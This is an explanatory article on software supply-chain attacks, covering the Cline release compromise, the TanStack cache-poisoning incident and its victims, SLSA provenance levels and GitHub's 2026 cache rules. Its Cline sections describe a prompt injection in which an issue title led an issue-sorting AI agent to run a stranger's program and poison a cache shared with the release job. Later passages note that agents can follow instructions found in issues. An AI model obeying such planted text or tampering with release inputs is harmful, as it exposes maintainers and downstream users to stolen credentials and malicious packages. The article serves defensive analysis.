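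The two security companies disagree about how dangerous this was. Likhith calls OpenClaw particularly dangerous to find on a machine because it has broad access to files and the terminal and runs a background service that survives a restart. Plate, who works for Endor Labs, points out that the script installed the package but did not install or start that service, and considers the incident closer to a prank than to a serious attack. Plate seems to be right, since most of the dangers on Likhith's list depend on the service running. Plate also saw no need for affected users to replace their passwords and keys. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline found no evidence that the release had exposed any user data.

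The official advisory rates the severity as low, which is fair for what version 2.3.0 did to the people who installed it. Bargury objects that the severity is as high as it gets, given what the person with the token could have put in that release. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* similarly points out that the same kind of script could have installed a credential stealer. A team deciding what its own issue-sorting agent may do should use Bargury's rating, because the team can't control what an attacker publishes.

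Until February 9, Cline's credentials for the extension registries were also exposed, in the same way as the npm token. Many editors install new versions of an extension automatically, so a malicious update could have spread to a large share of those five million installations before anyone had read about it. Cline's audit found no sign that anyone tried to publish one.

### How did the token get out?

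In the apparent sequence of events, an issue title misled the agent, the agent poisoned the cache, the nightly release leaked the token, and the thief published version 2.3.0. Good evidence supports most of these steps, but the middle of the sequence is an inference.

Cline confirms how it had configured the agent, that the agent shared a cache with the nightly release, that Cline deleted the wrong token, and that somebody used the remaining one on February 17. The January 28 issue is in a public archive. Khan's test, which used the mirror and not Cline's own repository, shows only that the agent would run a stranger's program. Nobody has published a log of a nightly run sending the credentials to an outsider.

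The sources handle this gap very differently. The Hacker News describes the route through the cache and writes that "this is exactly what happened", but it adds no evidence and also says it is unclear who was responsible. Cline is more careful. It explains what an attacker could do with the agent and the cache, then says that a third party used the token, without saying how that party got it. SafeDep states that the exact method of theft has not been publicly confirmed, and the AI Incident Database uses the word "reportedly".

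Bargury's published article makes the strongest claim, attributing the whole sequence, from the stolen credentials to the npm release, with "high confidence" to the account that opened the issue in January. But Bargury's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), the working notes of an investigation carried out with an AI agent, rates each claim separately in a table. It gives a low rating to the claim that this account published version 2.3.0, because no direct evidence links the two. The table is the better guide because the archive shows who opened an issue but can't show who was using an npm token three weeks later.

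The circumstantial case for the cache route is still fairly strong. Somebody tried to mislead the agent on January 28. On January 31, the nightly workflows, which held the credentials, started to fail in a way that suggests tampering with the cache. On February 10, an anonymous person claimed to have a working npm credential. Cline believed none were still active, but one was. All of this would be quite a coincidence if the token had leaked in some unrelated way, such as from a maintainer's laptop.

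The failed nightly runs look like an attack that partly went wrong, so they don't prove that the credentials left the machine. The writer of the email claimed to have a working OpenVSX credential, but Cline says it had already replaced that credential. Whoever took the token may also have passed it to somebody else. It seems likely that the token leaked through the poisoned cache, but much less certain that the person who opened the issue also published the release. Records of what the agent's job wrote to the cache, and of which outside addresses the nightly runs contacted, could settle whether the cache was the route. On February 10 Cline told Khan that it was still reviewing its past workflow activity.

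The motive is also uncertain. Bargury found that the same account had probed a test repository of the software company New Relic a day or two earlier, and he thinks its owner was a bug hunter who wanted to demonstrate the flaw. The choice of a harmless program fits that explanation, but a demonstration does not normally involve installing software on strangers' computers for eight hours.

### What Cline repaired

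Removing the agent eliminated the attack's entry point. Khan had suggested the milder fix of keeping the agent but removing its shell and editing tools, so that it could only read files and make the few GitHub requests needed to sort issues. A stranger could still have misled the agent, but it would have had far fewer ways to affect the cache.

Removing the cache from the publishing workflows was the more durable fix because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the agent. If Cline later adds another job that strangers can influence, the publishing workflows won't read anything that job writes to the cache. Khan estimates that the change adds a few minutes of build time.

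The repair at npm is harder to pin down. Cline was almost certainly using OIDC to publish there before the fix, although the advisory says that npm publishing "now uses" it. With OIDC, the workflow identifies itself with a short-lived identity token and needs no stored credential. Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases were published this way. Plate compares the bad version with a nightly one that also used OIDC, and the number in that nightly version's name looks like a timestamp for 12:17 UTC on February 17, seven hours before Cline released its fix. The npm documentation strongly recommends restricting traditional tokens once a project has set up OIDC, but Plate infers from the package's metadata that Cline had left them enabled. If so, OIDC protected only the releases that Cline made itself.

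In its replies, Cline mentions all of Khan's recommendations except separating nightly from production. The nightly version of February 17 still belonged to the same npm package as the production releases. Using only identity tokens would have prevented the release of version 2.3.0, because an attacker couldn't have stolen a credential and used it a week later. But a workflow that can publish nightly versions of a package can generally publish production versions too, so an attacker who gets false files into a nightly run could still publish a production version while that run lasts.

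## Why did read-only permissions not protect TanStack's releases?

On May 11, 2026, an attacker planted files in a release run of TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites, and published packages during that run. Cline's nightly workflow had made the same kind of attack possible. The attacker published without stealing an npm token, because the release workflow could obtain an identity token that npm accepted.

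The attacker got in through an ordinary pull request containing code, not through an AI agent. One of its commits carried the name "claude", but the attacker had made up that identity, and it had nothing to do with Anthropic's model.

The TanStack case matters for agents because it documents the step that is still only inferred in the Cline case. *Postmortem: TanStack npm supply-chain compromise* (Tanner Linsley, 2026) gives the false cache entry's size and key, the minute GitHub saved it, and the two release runs that restored it.

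### An entry that outlasted its pull request

On the evening of May 10, the attacker copied the repository of TanStack Router, which handles navigation between a website's pages. They gave the copy an unrelated name so it would not appear in searches for copies of the project. At about 10:49 UTC the next morning, they opened a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build".

The project's main test workflow did not run because no maintainer gave the approval it needed. Two other workflows started immediately because their trigger, `pull_request_target`, skips that approval. This trigger also runs workflows in the context of the repository that receives the pull request, not the fork it came from. One of the two workflows built the proposed code to measure how the change would affect the size of the finished library.

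At 11:11 the attacker replaced the pull request's contents with a version that included the harmful code, and the workflow built it. At 11:29 a 1.1 GB entry of packages went into the main branch's cache, under the key that the release workflow would compute from the lockfile. Two minutes later the attacker reset the pull request to show no changed files, closed it and deleted its branch.

Almost eight hours later, at 19:15 and 19:16, a maintainer merged two unrelated fixes. Each merge started a release run that restored the entry. Between 19:20 and 19:26, 84 malicious versions of 42 packages appeared on npm, two for each package.

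In *TanStack Compromised*, a post that the security company Lupin & Holmes published on the day of the attack, Carta (2026) puts the pull request's arrival at about 19:14 and counts only ten malicious versions. Linsley's times are surely more accurate, because they come from GitHub's and npm's records. They show that TanStack had most of a working day in which it could have stopped the attack by deleting one cache entry, whereas Carta's timeline leaves only a few minutes to notice anything.

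### What the read-only setting covered

The maintainers had considered the danger of building strangers' code and split the work into two jobs to guard against it. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* reproduces the workflow file comment in which they explained this precaution. The benchmark job built the proposed code, which they treated as untrusted, and had read-only permissions. A separate job ran only the project's own code and had enough write access to post the result as a comment on the pull request.

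This is a sensible design, and it worked for the repository token. The permissions in a workflow file determine what that token can do, and none of the accounts of the attack describes the benchmark job changing TanStack's source code. But a job saves cache entries with a separate credential internal to the runner. In a public discussion about improving cache isolation, GitHub explains that every workflow run received this credential automatically, whatever its permissions setting.

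The maintainers also overlooked where the cache entry would go. The trigger runs a workflow in the receiving repository's context, so the benchmark job used the same cache scope as the main branch. The attack needed both this shared scope and write access to the cache.

Carta lists the rights that the attacker gained by moving from one job to the other. With the cache added, the comparison looks like this:

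| | Benchmark job | Release job |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Read | Read and write |
| Pull requests | No access | Write |
| Identity token for publishing | No | Yes |
| Main branch's cache | Read and write | Read and write |

The maintainers could control the first three rows through the permissions setting, and they had set them carefully, but that setting could not change the last row. In Biba's terms, the workflow file described a low-integrity job and a high-integrity job, but the platform let the low-integrity job write data that the high-integrity job read.

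An agent's job can easily end up in the same position as TanStack's benchmark job. GitHub's discussion lists workflows driven by AI or agents alongside those triggered by pull requests, since both may handle untrusted input. A team that assumes its agent can't change anything because it has a read-only token is making the same mistake as TanStack.

### A weakness known since 2024

Adnan Khan, who later reported the flaw in Cline's workflows, described this class of weakness in 2024. In a later article, *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, he writes that before then, projects commonly ran untrusted code under the pull_request_target trigger with a read-only token and no secrets. Most developers, including Khan, considered this secure. The article describes a workflow at Angular, a widely used web framework, that had the same restrictions and was still exposed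 through the cache.

An expert would therefore have accepted TanStack's design until about two years earlier. Linsley admits that nobody at TanStack had audited the workflows that used this trigger, although its dangers were well known. TanStack was probably not unusual in this. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) cites developers who said after the attack that many organizations still did not know their workflows shared a cache.

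TanStack put some of the blame on GitHub. *TanStack weighs invitation-only pull requests after supply chain attack* (Anderson, 2026) quotes the team as saying that cache scoping "shouldn't silently bridge fork PRs and base-repo branches". (A fork is a copy of a repository, such as the attacker's.) The team also acknowledged that GitHub warns against using this trigger to build or run the contents of a pull request, which the benchmark job did.

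So TanStack broke a rule, but it had also removed what the rule most obviously protects, which is secrets and write access to the code. Nothing in the workflow file showed that anything dangerous was left. "Read-only" is a misleading label for a job that can write to a store the release depends on. GitHub's June change suggests that GitHub now agrees.

Carta says the company's scanning product found the whole route on April 16, 25 days before the attack, and immediately alerted customers who used the affected packages. Carta does not mention anyone telling TanStack. The post is partly an advertisement, and the claim is hard to check, but it is plausible because the workflow files were public, and a reader who knew about Khan's work could have found the problem in them without running anything.

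### Two failed runs that still published

The attacker's files broke TanStack's tests, so both release runs failed and the workflow skipped its publishing step. The malicious packages still reached npm because code in the release job obtained the workflow's identity token and used it to publish directly.

TanStack had configured npm to accept packages from this workflow on the main branch. npm checked which workflow a package came from but not which step, so it accepted the attacker's packages. Linsley points out that any code running in such a workflow can get a token that lets it publish, and that nobody reviews individual releases. The workflow required passing tests only for its own publish step, which the attacker didn't need. The packages even carried valid provenance, because TanStack's real release workflow had produced them.

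The attacker's code ran inside the publishing workflow and published under its identity. Linsley's summary says that the workflow "itself was not compromised", but this is true only in the sense that nobody altered the workflow's file.

Linsley attributes the attack to three weaknesses: a workflow that built strangers' code in the repository's own context, a cache shared between that workflow and the release, and a release job that let any code it ran obtain the identity token. The attack needed all three, so fixing any one would have stopped it. Turning off the cache in the release workflow, as Cline did, looks like the easiest fix, because the benchmark could have kept building strangers' code.

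### Detection by outsiders

TanStack learned of the attack from other people. In the summary, Linsley credits a researcher at StepSecurity, the company that also flagged the false Cline release, with detecting it within 20 minutes. The timeline in the same document credits a user named carlini, who opened a public issue at about 19:50 with a technical analysis and a list of 14 of the 42 packages. That was about 30 minutes after the first batch of packages and 24 after the second, so the summary's figure is slightly low. Automated scanners may have been quicker. According to Appwrite, a developer tools company, the security company Socket says its scanner flagged every malicious version within six minutes of publication.

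Linsley also considers it lucky that the tests failed, because the ordinary publishing step, which would have produced cleaner-looking packages, never ran. A more careful attacker might have gone on publishing unnoticed for hours. It also helped that the attacker had copied code from earlier attacks, which made it easier for researchers to recognize. The failed runs don't seem to have alerted anyone at TanStack, which had no monitoring of its own releases and began responding about ten minutes after the public issue appeared.

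By about 20:10 one maintainer had removed everyone else's right to change the code, in case the attacker controlled a maintainer's computer. By 21:00 the maintainers had scanned all 295 TanStack packages and identified the affected ones, and by 21:30 they had traced the attack to the benchmark workflow.

Withdrawing the packages was harder. npm does not let a project remove a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack could remove almost none of the affected versions itself. Marking them as deprecated warns users but does not prevent installation, so TanStack had to ask npm's security staff to take them down. Linsley says this adds hours during which people can still install the malicious versions.

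### Repairs and open questions

That evening TanStack deleted every cache entry in all its repositories and restructured the benchmark workflow. It also pinned each outside component its workflows use to an exact version, so that nobody could change one without TanStack noticing.

TanStack's follow-up, *Hardening TanStack After the npm Compromise*, announced broader changes. The project stopped using pull_request_target in its automated checks and switched off its package and workflow caches. It also now waits a set period before installing new versions of third-party packages, to give others time to catch malicious ones.

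Masiero's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack replaced the trigger with workflow_run, which GitHub recommends. This alone would not have solved the cache problem because, according to GitHub, runs that workflow_run started after an outsider's pull request could also write to the default-branch cache until GitHub restricted cache writing in June. In the weeks before that restriction, TanStack's decision to switch off its caches probably protected the releases more than the new trigger did.

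TanStack has also considered accepting pull requests by invitation only, which would require contributors to open an issue or start a discussion first. The team called this a radical step, because many maintainers started out by sending a project an unsolicited change. Masiero writes that TanStack concedes the measure would not have prevented the attack. That concession is hard to understand, because the attack began with a stranger's pull request. A project has much less reason to turn strangers away if its untrusted jobs can't affect its releases.

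Linsley published the postmortem on the day of the attack, with ten questions still open, including how the altered packages got into the cache. Linsley assumed that the benchmark job ran the standard caching step, which saved them when the job ended, but had yet to confirm this from the logs. Carta instead describes the attacker's code writing the entry itself, using the job's cache credential. The false entry came from the benchmark job in both accounts, so the basic explanation holds, but the right fix depends on which account is correct. TanStack plans to use a caching step that restores entries and never saves them. This would prevent the accidental save that Linsley describes, but it would not have stopped hostile code from using the credential directly, at least until GitHub's change in June.

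Linsley also asked whether the attack depended on Nx Cloud, the hosted build service, or would have worked with GitHub's cache alone. Other questions were whether a second group of cache entries was also false, whether the attacker had got into any maintainer's computer, and how many people had downloaded the malicious versions.

Neither Anderson's nor Masiero's account of the follow-up mentions an answer to any of these questions. The follow-up makes it largely moot whether other TanStack repositories had a workflow like the benchmark, since the project no longer uses the trigger anywhere. Centraleyes' *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code* reports that, according to TanStack, the attack affected only the one repository. Users can tell from this which packages were safe, but not whether the other repositories had the same weakness.

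### A missed credential at Grafana Labs

The malicious packages stole credentials, including cloud service keys and GitHub tokens, from any machine that installed them. They also tried to publish infected versions of other packages the victim maintained.

Even a warning after six minutes would have come too late for some users. Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company, runs its own build machines, and the malicious code ran on them at 19:21 UTC, less than a minute after the first packages appeared, according to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

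Grafana Labs noticed and replaced the credentials it believed the code had stolen, but it missed one. On May 14 somebody used that credential, which belonged to an automated account, to make a first malicious change and then copy all of the company's repositories. A ransom demand followed on the evening of May 15. The security team learned of it the next morning and confirmed the break-in that afternoon, five days after the packages had run. Cline had made a similar mistake in replacing credentials three months earlier.

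The company refused to pay. Most of its code is public anyway, but the private repositories included internal tools and business contacts' names and email addresses. It suspended all its GitHub applications and froze non-critical code changes on May 18. It began lifting the freeze on May 26, one repository at a time. Before work on a repository could resume, staff had to review all of it and move it to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

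The review says that the attacker downloaded the code but did not alter it. But its timeline records a malicious change on May 14 and, three days later, the reversal of every change made by the accounts the attacker had used. Mandiant, a security company that Grafana Labs hired to check its findings, reported more narrowly that it found no evidence of tampering in public repositories or in production code delivered to users. Both investigations concluded that the attacker had not reached customers' production systems.

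Other victims found out much later. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub Repositories* (2026) reports that on May 22 somebody used a former employee's account to copy about 170 private repositories from CrowdSec, a French security company. The employee had just left, and CrowdSec had kept the account open so that they could finish some work. The company closed the account three days later without knowing about the copy, and learned of it only after the code appeared on an online forum in September.

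CrowdSec blames the TanStack packages for the stolen token and says GitHub's support staff confirmed this, but it has not published GitHub's findings or said which package reached the employee's laptop. OpenAI and Mistral AI have also reported affected devices. Two devices were affected at OpenAI, and the attacker used them to access a limited set of internal code repositories.

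## What does build provenance prove, and when does it require isolated caches?

A developer who required provenance for every install would have rejected the unauthorized version of Cline, which had none, but accepted the malicious versions of TanStack's packages. TanStack's provenance records were genuine and correctly named the project's repository, release workflow and main branch.

Provenance is a signed record of which build platform made an artifact, from which source and by which process. It is good evidence of where a package came from, but much weaker evidence that nobody interfered with the build, unless the platform also isolates builds from one another. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of build security, and only the highest requires this isolation, including isolation of caches.

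### What the record contains

Lewis's *Understanding GitHub Artifact Attestations* shows a record from the beta version of GitHub's provenance feature. The record identifies the repository, the branch, the workflow file, the event that started the run, the exact source code version, the type of build machine, and the run itself. The signed statement containing the record also includes the artifact's content hash, which ties the record to one file.

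The record contains much less about what the build read. Lewis's example lists only one dependency, the source code. Under SLSA's specification, platforms need only make a best effort to list a build's dependencies, even at the highest level. According to the specification, the record also does not directly capture a build's communication with its caches, so users have to judge from the builder's identity whether that communication was safe. A platform can therefore follow the format correctly without recording that a release restored a cache entry, let alone who wrote the entry.

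### Who signs it

On GitHub, a workflow step requests an identity token that describes the current run. The step sends the token to Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore checks that GitHub issued the token and returns a certificate that is valid for ten minutes and contains most of the same facts. The step then signs the provenance record with the certificate's private key. GitHub stores the result and, for public repositories, writes it to a public log that nobody can alter later.

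The signing step runs on the same machine as the build, so other code in the job might get the private key and sign a false record. Lewis explains that Sigstore limits the damage because an attacker could change the record but not the certificate, which GitHub's verification tool relies on. This protects users from a package that falsely claims to come from a different build. TanStack's attacker didn't need to fake the package's origin, because it came from TanStack's real release workflow, as users expected.

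### What a consumer checks

SLSA's specification describes verification in three steps. First, the verifier checks the signature on the provenance record, compares the artifact's hash with the one in the record, and looks up the builder in a list prepared in advance. The list contains the builders the verifier trusts and the highest SLSA level it trusts each one to meet. Second, the verifier compares the record with what it expects for the package, including the repository and build settings, and rejects settings it doesn't recognize. The optional third step repeats the process for the package's dependencies.

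A project can publish the expectations, or the verifier can accept the first version it sees and raise an alert when a later record differs. The package registry can run these checks when somebody uploads a package, users can run them when they download it, and a separate monitoring service can run them continuously. SLSA recommends checking at the registry whenever possible, since this protects every user at once.

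Somebody does have to check, though. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* warns that generating these records brings no security benefit unless people verify them. (An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, and provenance is one kind.) The two incidents fare very differently under the checks:

| Check | Cline 2.3.0 | TanStack's malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| Does the package have provenance? | No | Yes |
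| Do the signature and hash match? | Nothing to check | Yes |
| Are the repository and workflow the expected ones? | Nothing to check | Yes |
| Did the builder keep other runs from poisoning its cache? | Nothing to check | No |

SLSA's specification lists uploading a package without provenance as a separate threat, and the remedy is to refuse the package. Even SLSA's lowest level is enough for this. A verifier that compared Cline's release with the previous one would also have detected the change, as StepSecurity's monitoring did.

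No such rule would have caught the TanStack packages. They would have passed the first three checks, which concern the package and its record. The last check concerns the platform, and a verifier can't perform it by looking at the record.

### The three build levels

Version 1.2 of SLSA, the current one, has three build levels above zero:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
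| Build L1 | A record of how the platform built the package | Mistakes |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | A hardened platform that isolates builds and protects the signing key | Tampering during the build |

At SLSA L1, the provenance record may be unsigned and incomplete, and it is trivial to forge, according to the specification. It can still reveal a mistake, such as a release built from code that never reached the official repository.

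L2 adds the signature. The platform must have some control that stops its users from tampering with the record, but the specification sets no minimum strength for that control and says an attack on L2 "may be easy to perform". L2 is still useful, for example when an attacker publishes a package under the same name as a company's internal one, hoping that a misconfigured machine will fetch the wrong copy. The attacker can't produce a record showing that the package came from the company's repository, so a machine that checks provenance will reject it.

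At L3, the steps that a project defines must not be able to access the signing key. The platform's control plane, which starts builds and records them, must generate or verify the record's contents. A notable exception is the output's hash, which the build may report itself even if the control plane never confirms that the build produced that file. SLSA doesn't treat this as a problem, because an attacker who falsely claims to have built someone else's package gets a record that names the attacker's repository.

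SLSA's two upper levels differ in whom the user trusts, according to its maintainers' post about the TanStack attack. At L2 it is every developer who can influence the project's build, and at L3 it is the platform.

An early draft of SLSA also had a fourth level, which required each build to have a complete list of its dependencies and to use nothing outside that list. This would have come closer to showing what a release took from a cache. The current version mentions these requirements only as possible future additions.

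### Level 3's isolation rules

An L3 platform must guarantee all of the following, even between builds that belong to the same project:

- No build can access the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- Two builds that run at the same time can't influence each other.
- No build can persist into, or influence, the environment of a later build, so each build gets a fresh one.
- No build can inject false entries into a cache that another build uses.
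- The platform opens no service that lets outsiders influence a build remotely, unless the provenance records all such interactions.

The fourth rule is Biba's ban on writing upward, applied to a build cache. It should also cover an issue-sorting agent's job, even though that job doesn't build anything. SLSA's summary of L3 requires the platform to prevent "runs" from influencing one another, and the platform can't identify in advance which runs will be dangerous.

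SLSA expresses the same rule by requiring a build's output to be identical with or without the cache. Taken literally, this would reject legitimate builds whose output differs on every run, so the sensible reading is that the cache itself must not affect the output.

The specification's list of threats gives more detail on how to comply. The cache key should cover all the inputs to an entry, including the inputs to those inputs. In addition, either only the control plane should be able to write to the cache, or every entry should have its own L3 provenance.

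GitHub's cache met neither condition when TanStack's attacker used it. Each project chose its own keys, and GitHub gave every kind of run permission to write. The entries also had nothing like provenance. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*, a post on a small technical blog, reports that GitHub's listing of cache entries doesn't show which run, person, event or version of the code created them. Investigators have to compare an entry's timestamp with the times of known runs.

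SLSA's maintainers say the TanStack attack violated three of the five rules: those on caches, secrets, and later builds. It clearly violated the cache rule. Counting the secrets rule is reasonable, because the attacker's code obtained the identity token that Sigstore accepts in exchange for a signing certificate. Counting the rule on later builds seems to count the cache violation twice, since the release ran on a fresh machine and only the cache connected it to the earlier run.

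The cache rule makes no exception for a cache that the build chose to use, so it still applied when TanStack's release workflow requested one. L3 does accept an outside influence that the build specifically requested, and it doesn't require the platform to stop a project from running a risky build, so one could argue that TanStack was at fault rather than the platform. But the workflow was meant to retrieve the packages in its lockfile, not a stranger's version of them.

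Cline's nightly release broke the cache rule in the same way, if the likely account of that attack is right. The rule on secrets would have helped Cline less, because it protects the platform's own secrets, and the npm token was Cline's and was meant to be available to the nightly job. L3 would have protected that token only by keeping false files out of the job. If such a token is stolen, L3 reduces the harm only if the registry or users reject packages without the right provenance.

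### Did TanStack's packages have Level 3 provenance?

On the day of the attack, Kurmi (2026) reported for StepSecurity that the malicious packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance and called this an extremely rare escalation. Several other reports described the packages the same way. SLSA's maintainers replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong. They said that npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, and that the platform that built TanStack's packages did not meet Level 3's isolation requirements.

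The framework's maintainers are right. A verifier takes the level from its own list of trusted builders and treats any builder not on the list as L1. TanStack's records named GitHub's ordinary hosted runner as the builder, and GitHub claims only L2 for its attestations when a project uses them without further measures.

A valid signature is also compatible with any SLSA build level from L2 up, so it doesn't prove that a build met Level 3. TanStack's packages had valid signatures, but their builds had not met the Level 3 requirements, which are SLSA's strictest. Readers who accepted the Level 3 claim might have wrongly concluded that those requirements had failed.

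The same question came up in SLSA's *Comparison to new GitHub Artifact Attestations*, a discussion among people who maintain and use SLSA's tools. One participant asked whether their project, which had no unrecorded build settings, could claim L3 with GitHub's feature. The answer was no, because a level applies to a builder and has to hold for every project that uses that builder. Otherwise, users would have to read the workflow of every package they depend on.

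Under the maintainers' correction, a platform that allows cache poisoning was never at L3, so no case of cache poisoning can count against L3, and the label is only as reliable as the assessment behind it. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (Khan, 2024) had already warned that an attacker could use GitHub's cache to tamper with a "SLSA Level 3" artifact whose build produced signed provenance, and leave no trace. By SLSA's rules, that build did not qualify for Level 3, but its users could not have learned this from the signature.

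### GitHub's route to Level 3

GitHub recommends that projects reach L3 with a reusable workflow, a workflow file that other workflows can call. An organization can keep one for all its projects. In a post on reaching L3, GitHub says the critical difference between L2 and L3 is that L3 uses a reusable workflow to generate provenance.

A reusable workflow's jobs run on separate virtual machines from the other jobs in the project's workflow. If the signing happens there, code in the project's own jobs can't reach the signing key. This solves the problem Lewis gives as the main reason GitHub's feature reaches only L2 by itself. Having to pass files between jobs makes the project's workflow more complicated, but Lewis thinks the extra security is worth it.

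But jobs on separate machines can still share a cache, as the agent and the nightly release did in the example repository. The reusable workflow may help with cache poisoning, depending on whether it builds the package or only produces the provenance. SLSA's generators for GitHub only produce the provenance, and the project builds the package in its own job. SLSA's builders do both, and SLSA says they let a project meet L3's requirements for isolation as well as provenance.

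A generator keeps the signing key safe, but the project's build job may still restore a poisoned cache. The generator would then sign an accurate record of a harmful package. A builder moves the build to the shared workflow, where the project's maintainers can't add a caching step. This is safer, provided the shared workflow doesn't restore a cache that less trusted jobs can write to. SLSA (2023) names reusable workflows and temporary virtual machines as the basis for isolation in one of its builders, but neither controls who can write to a cache. A shared workflow is therefore safest if it doesn't restore any caches.

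GitHub's documentation page on attestations says that reusable workflows "can provide isolation between the build process and the calling workflow" but doesn't mention caches. A team that follows the page could reasonably believe it has reached L3 while its release still installs packages from a cache that an agent's job can write to. GitHub restricted cache writes in June 2026, which makes this less likely, but the restriction applies only to runs that outsiders can trigger.

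According to SLSA's guide to its own tools, using the reusable workflows is not enough to meet every L3 requirement, partly because they don't distribute provenance to users.

SLSA's maintainers point out that when projects use a shared workflow, users' trust "moves rather than disappears", from each project's developers to whoever controls the workflow. This is usually a good trade, since experts can examine one workflow much more thoroughly than hundreds. The shared workflow also protects a release from an agent that can edit its own project's files but has no access to the shared ones. But a mistake in the shared workflow affects every project that uses it.

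Users get this benefit only if they check which workflow did the signing. When Lewis described GitHub's verification tool, it compared the certificate with the owner or repository the user expected. A package from any other workflow in the same repository would pass that check, even if that workflow never called the shared one. SLSA's example of a verifier's list is stricter because it names the specific workflow the verifier trusts up to L3.

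### A vendor's claim of full isolation

Chainguard, which sells container images (software packaged with everything it needs to run), claims to meet L3 in full. In *Proven, not promised*, the company writes that it runs each build in its own temporary environment and does the signing away from the build machines. It also writes that a build is isolated only if malicious code cannot poison a shared cache. Its earlier post, *This Shit Is Hard*, argues that off-the-shelf containers no longer provide enough isolation for L3.

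This is Chainguard's description of its own product, but it has some outside support. Chainguard hired Coalfire, a security assessment company, which examined the controls on build isolation, changes to the system, provenance and signing keys, and found that the system met the L3 requirements. SLSA has no universal certification program, so a paid assessment is about as much as a customer can expect at present. Under SLSA, only vendors who assess themselves are expected to publish their evidence.

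Chainguard's announcement doesn't explain how its caches work. A customer worried about cache poisoning could ask the company SLSA's questions about which caches builds can access, how the platform fills them, and how it validates their contents before use.

Chainguard also tells customers that they benefit without doing anything. This is true of the isolation, which protects the image during the build. If somebody replaces the image on its way to the customer, the provenance helps only if the customer checks it.

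A draft SLSA Build Environment track would provide signed evidence about the machine image a build runs on, how the platform deployed it, and the computers that host it. Users could then check some of what they now have to take on trust from the platform's operator.

### What Level 3 leaves out

L3 is a guarantee about how a platform turns source code into a package, not about whether the project should have run a particular workflow. SLSA's maintainers say that TanStack's use of `pull_request_target` to build strangers' code falls entirely outside the framework. An L3 platform would have kept that job's files away from the release, but it would not have stopped the job from leaking any credentials it held, including a publishing token if the project had given it one.

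Dependencies are another gap. A package's level doesn't depend on the levels of the packages it includes, because SLSA's designers thought a stricter rule would prevent anyone from making progress until all their suppliers had. If a release downloads a malicious package from npm without using any cache, an L3 platform will include it in the build and correctly sign the result. On May 11, TanStack's users could have had perfectly isolated builds that still included the malicious versions.

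L3 also offers little protection against an agent that works inside the release job. If a project lets an agent write release notes or fix a failing build just before publication, the agent is one of the steps that the project defined. The platform must keep the signing key away from the agent, but the agent can change the files that go into the package, and the platform will treat those changes as part of the build.

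More commonly, an agent proposes a change and a person approves it. The agent might have followed an instruction in an issue or made a mistake, and the change might weaken a security check without the reviewer noticing. The platform then builds exactly what the repository contains, so every provenance check correctly passes even though the source code was already harmful.

### What the Source Track adds

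Version 1.2 of SLSA introduced the Source Track, which has four levels and covers how a change gets into the source code. Source L1 requires a version control system. L2 requires a history that nobody can rewrite, along with signed records of who made each change and when. L3 requires the hosting service to enforce the project's own rules, such as passing certain tests, and to record that it did so. At L4, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch.

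These claims apply only from when a project adopts the controls. If a maintainer switches off a control, even briefly, the claims must start again from a new version of the code. This makes it harder for someone to disable a rule, add a change and quietly restore the rule.

Users can require source records alongside build provenance, but doing so would not have stopped either incident. Nobody altered Cline's source code to make version 2.3.0, and TanStack's release runs started from two legitimate changes that a maintainer had merged. The Source Track is more relevant to agents that write code, and its definitions are quite demanding for them.

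SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent can't count as one. At L4, a change must either be submitted by one trusted person and reviewed by another, or be reviewed by two trusted people. If an agent submits the change, two humans have to review it. A developer who asks an agent for code and then approves it alone has not met L4, even though the author and reviewer have different account names. SLSA treats one person controlling several accounts as a threat for much the same reason.

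However, SLSA lets a project permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from a policy such as two-person review. A trusted robot is an automated system, such as GitHub's dependency updater Dependabot, that the project has authorized to act in specific contexts. SLSA requires that no single person can influence its identity or code. The specification's list of threats is stricter. It describes an attacker who takes over a robot account that can submit changes without review, and it recommends that two people review such changes anyway.

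The stricter advice is better for agents. An agent could meet the definition of a trusted robot, with a fixed identity and program code that nobody can change alone, and still follow instructions that a stranger wrote in an issue. SLSA suggests that a hosting service might ask for L3 build provenance and L4 source for the robot's own software. These would be good evidence that nobody had tampered with the agent's program, but the agent's behavior also depends on the text it reads, which neither record covers.

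## What do GitHub's 2026 cache rules guarantee, and to whom?

SLSA's Level 3 makes the build platform responsible for stopping one run from planting files in a cache that another run uses. GitHub took on part of that responsibility in 2026. Since June 26, a run that a stranger can start has not been able to write to the default-branch cache, and maintainers don't have to configure anything for this rule to apply. Since September, a team has also been able to limit any job's cache access by adding a setting to the workflow file. Without that setting, an agent that runs on a timer can still write to the cache.

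### Write access for every run

Until June, GitHub gave every run a credential that could read and write the cache, whatever event started the run. Outsiders could cause several of these events, for instance by commenting on an issue or by opening a pull request in a repository that used the `pull_request_target` trigger.

Under this rule, a job could be a cache poisoning risk even if it had an empty list of permissions and didn't use a cache. The *CodeQL documentation*, which covers GitHub's code-scanning tool, gives an example of a workflow with one such job, which starts when somebody comments. The job was a risk because a commenter could get code to run in the context of the default branch.

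Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, says that many early defaults in GitHub Actions favored ease of use over security. For example, the repository token could at first read and write almost everything in a repository. GitHub made it read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new organizations and repositories, and existing ones had to opt in. This caution is understandable, because the service runs 71 million jobs a day and almost any change to a default will break somebody's workflow. But it also lets the oldest projects, which often have the most users, keep the weakest settings for years.

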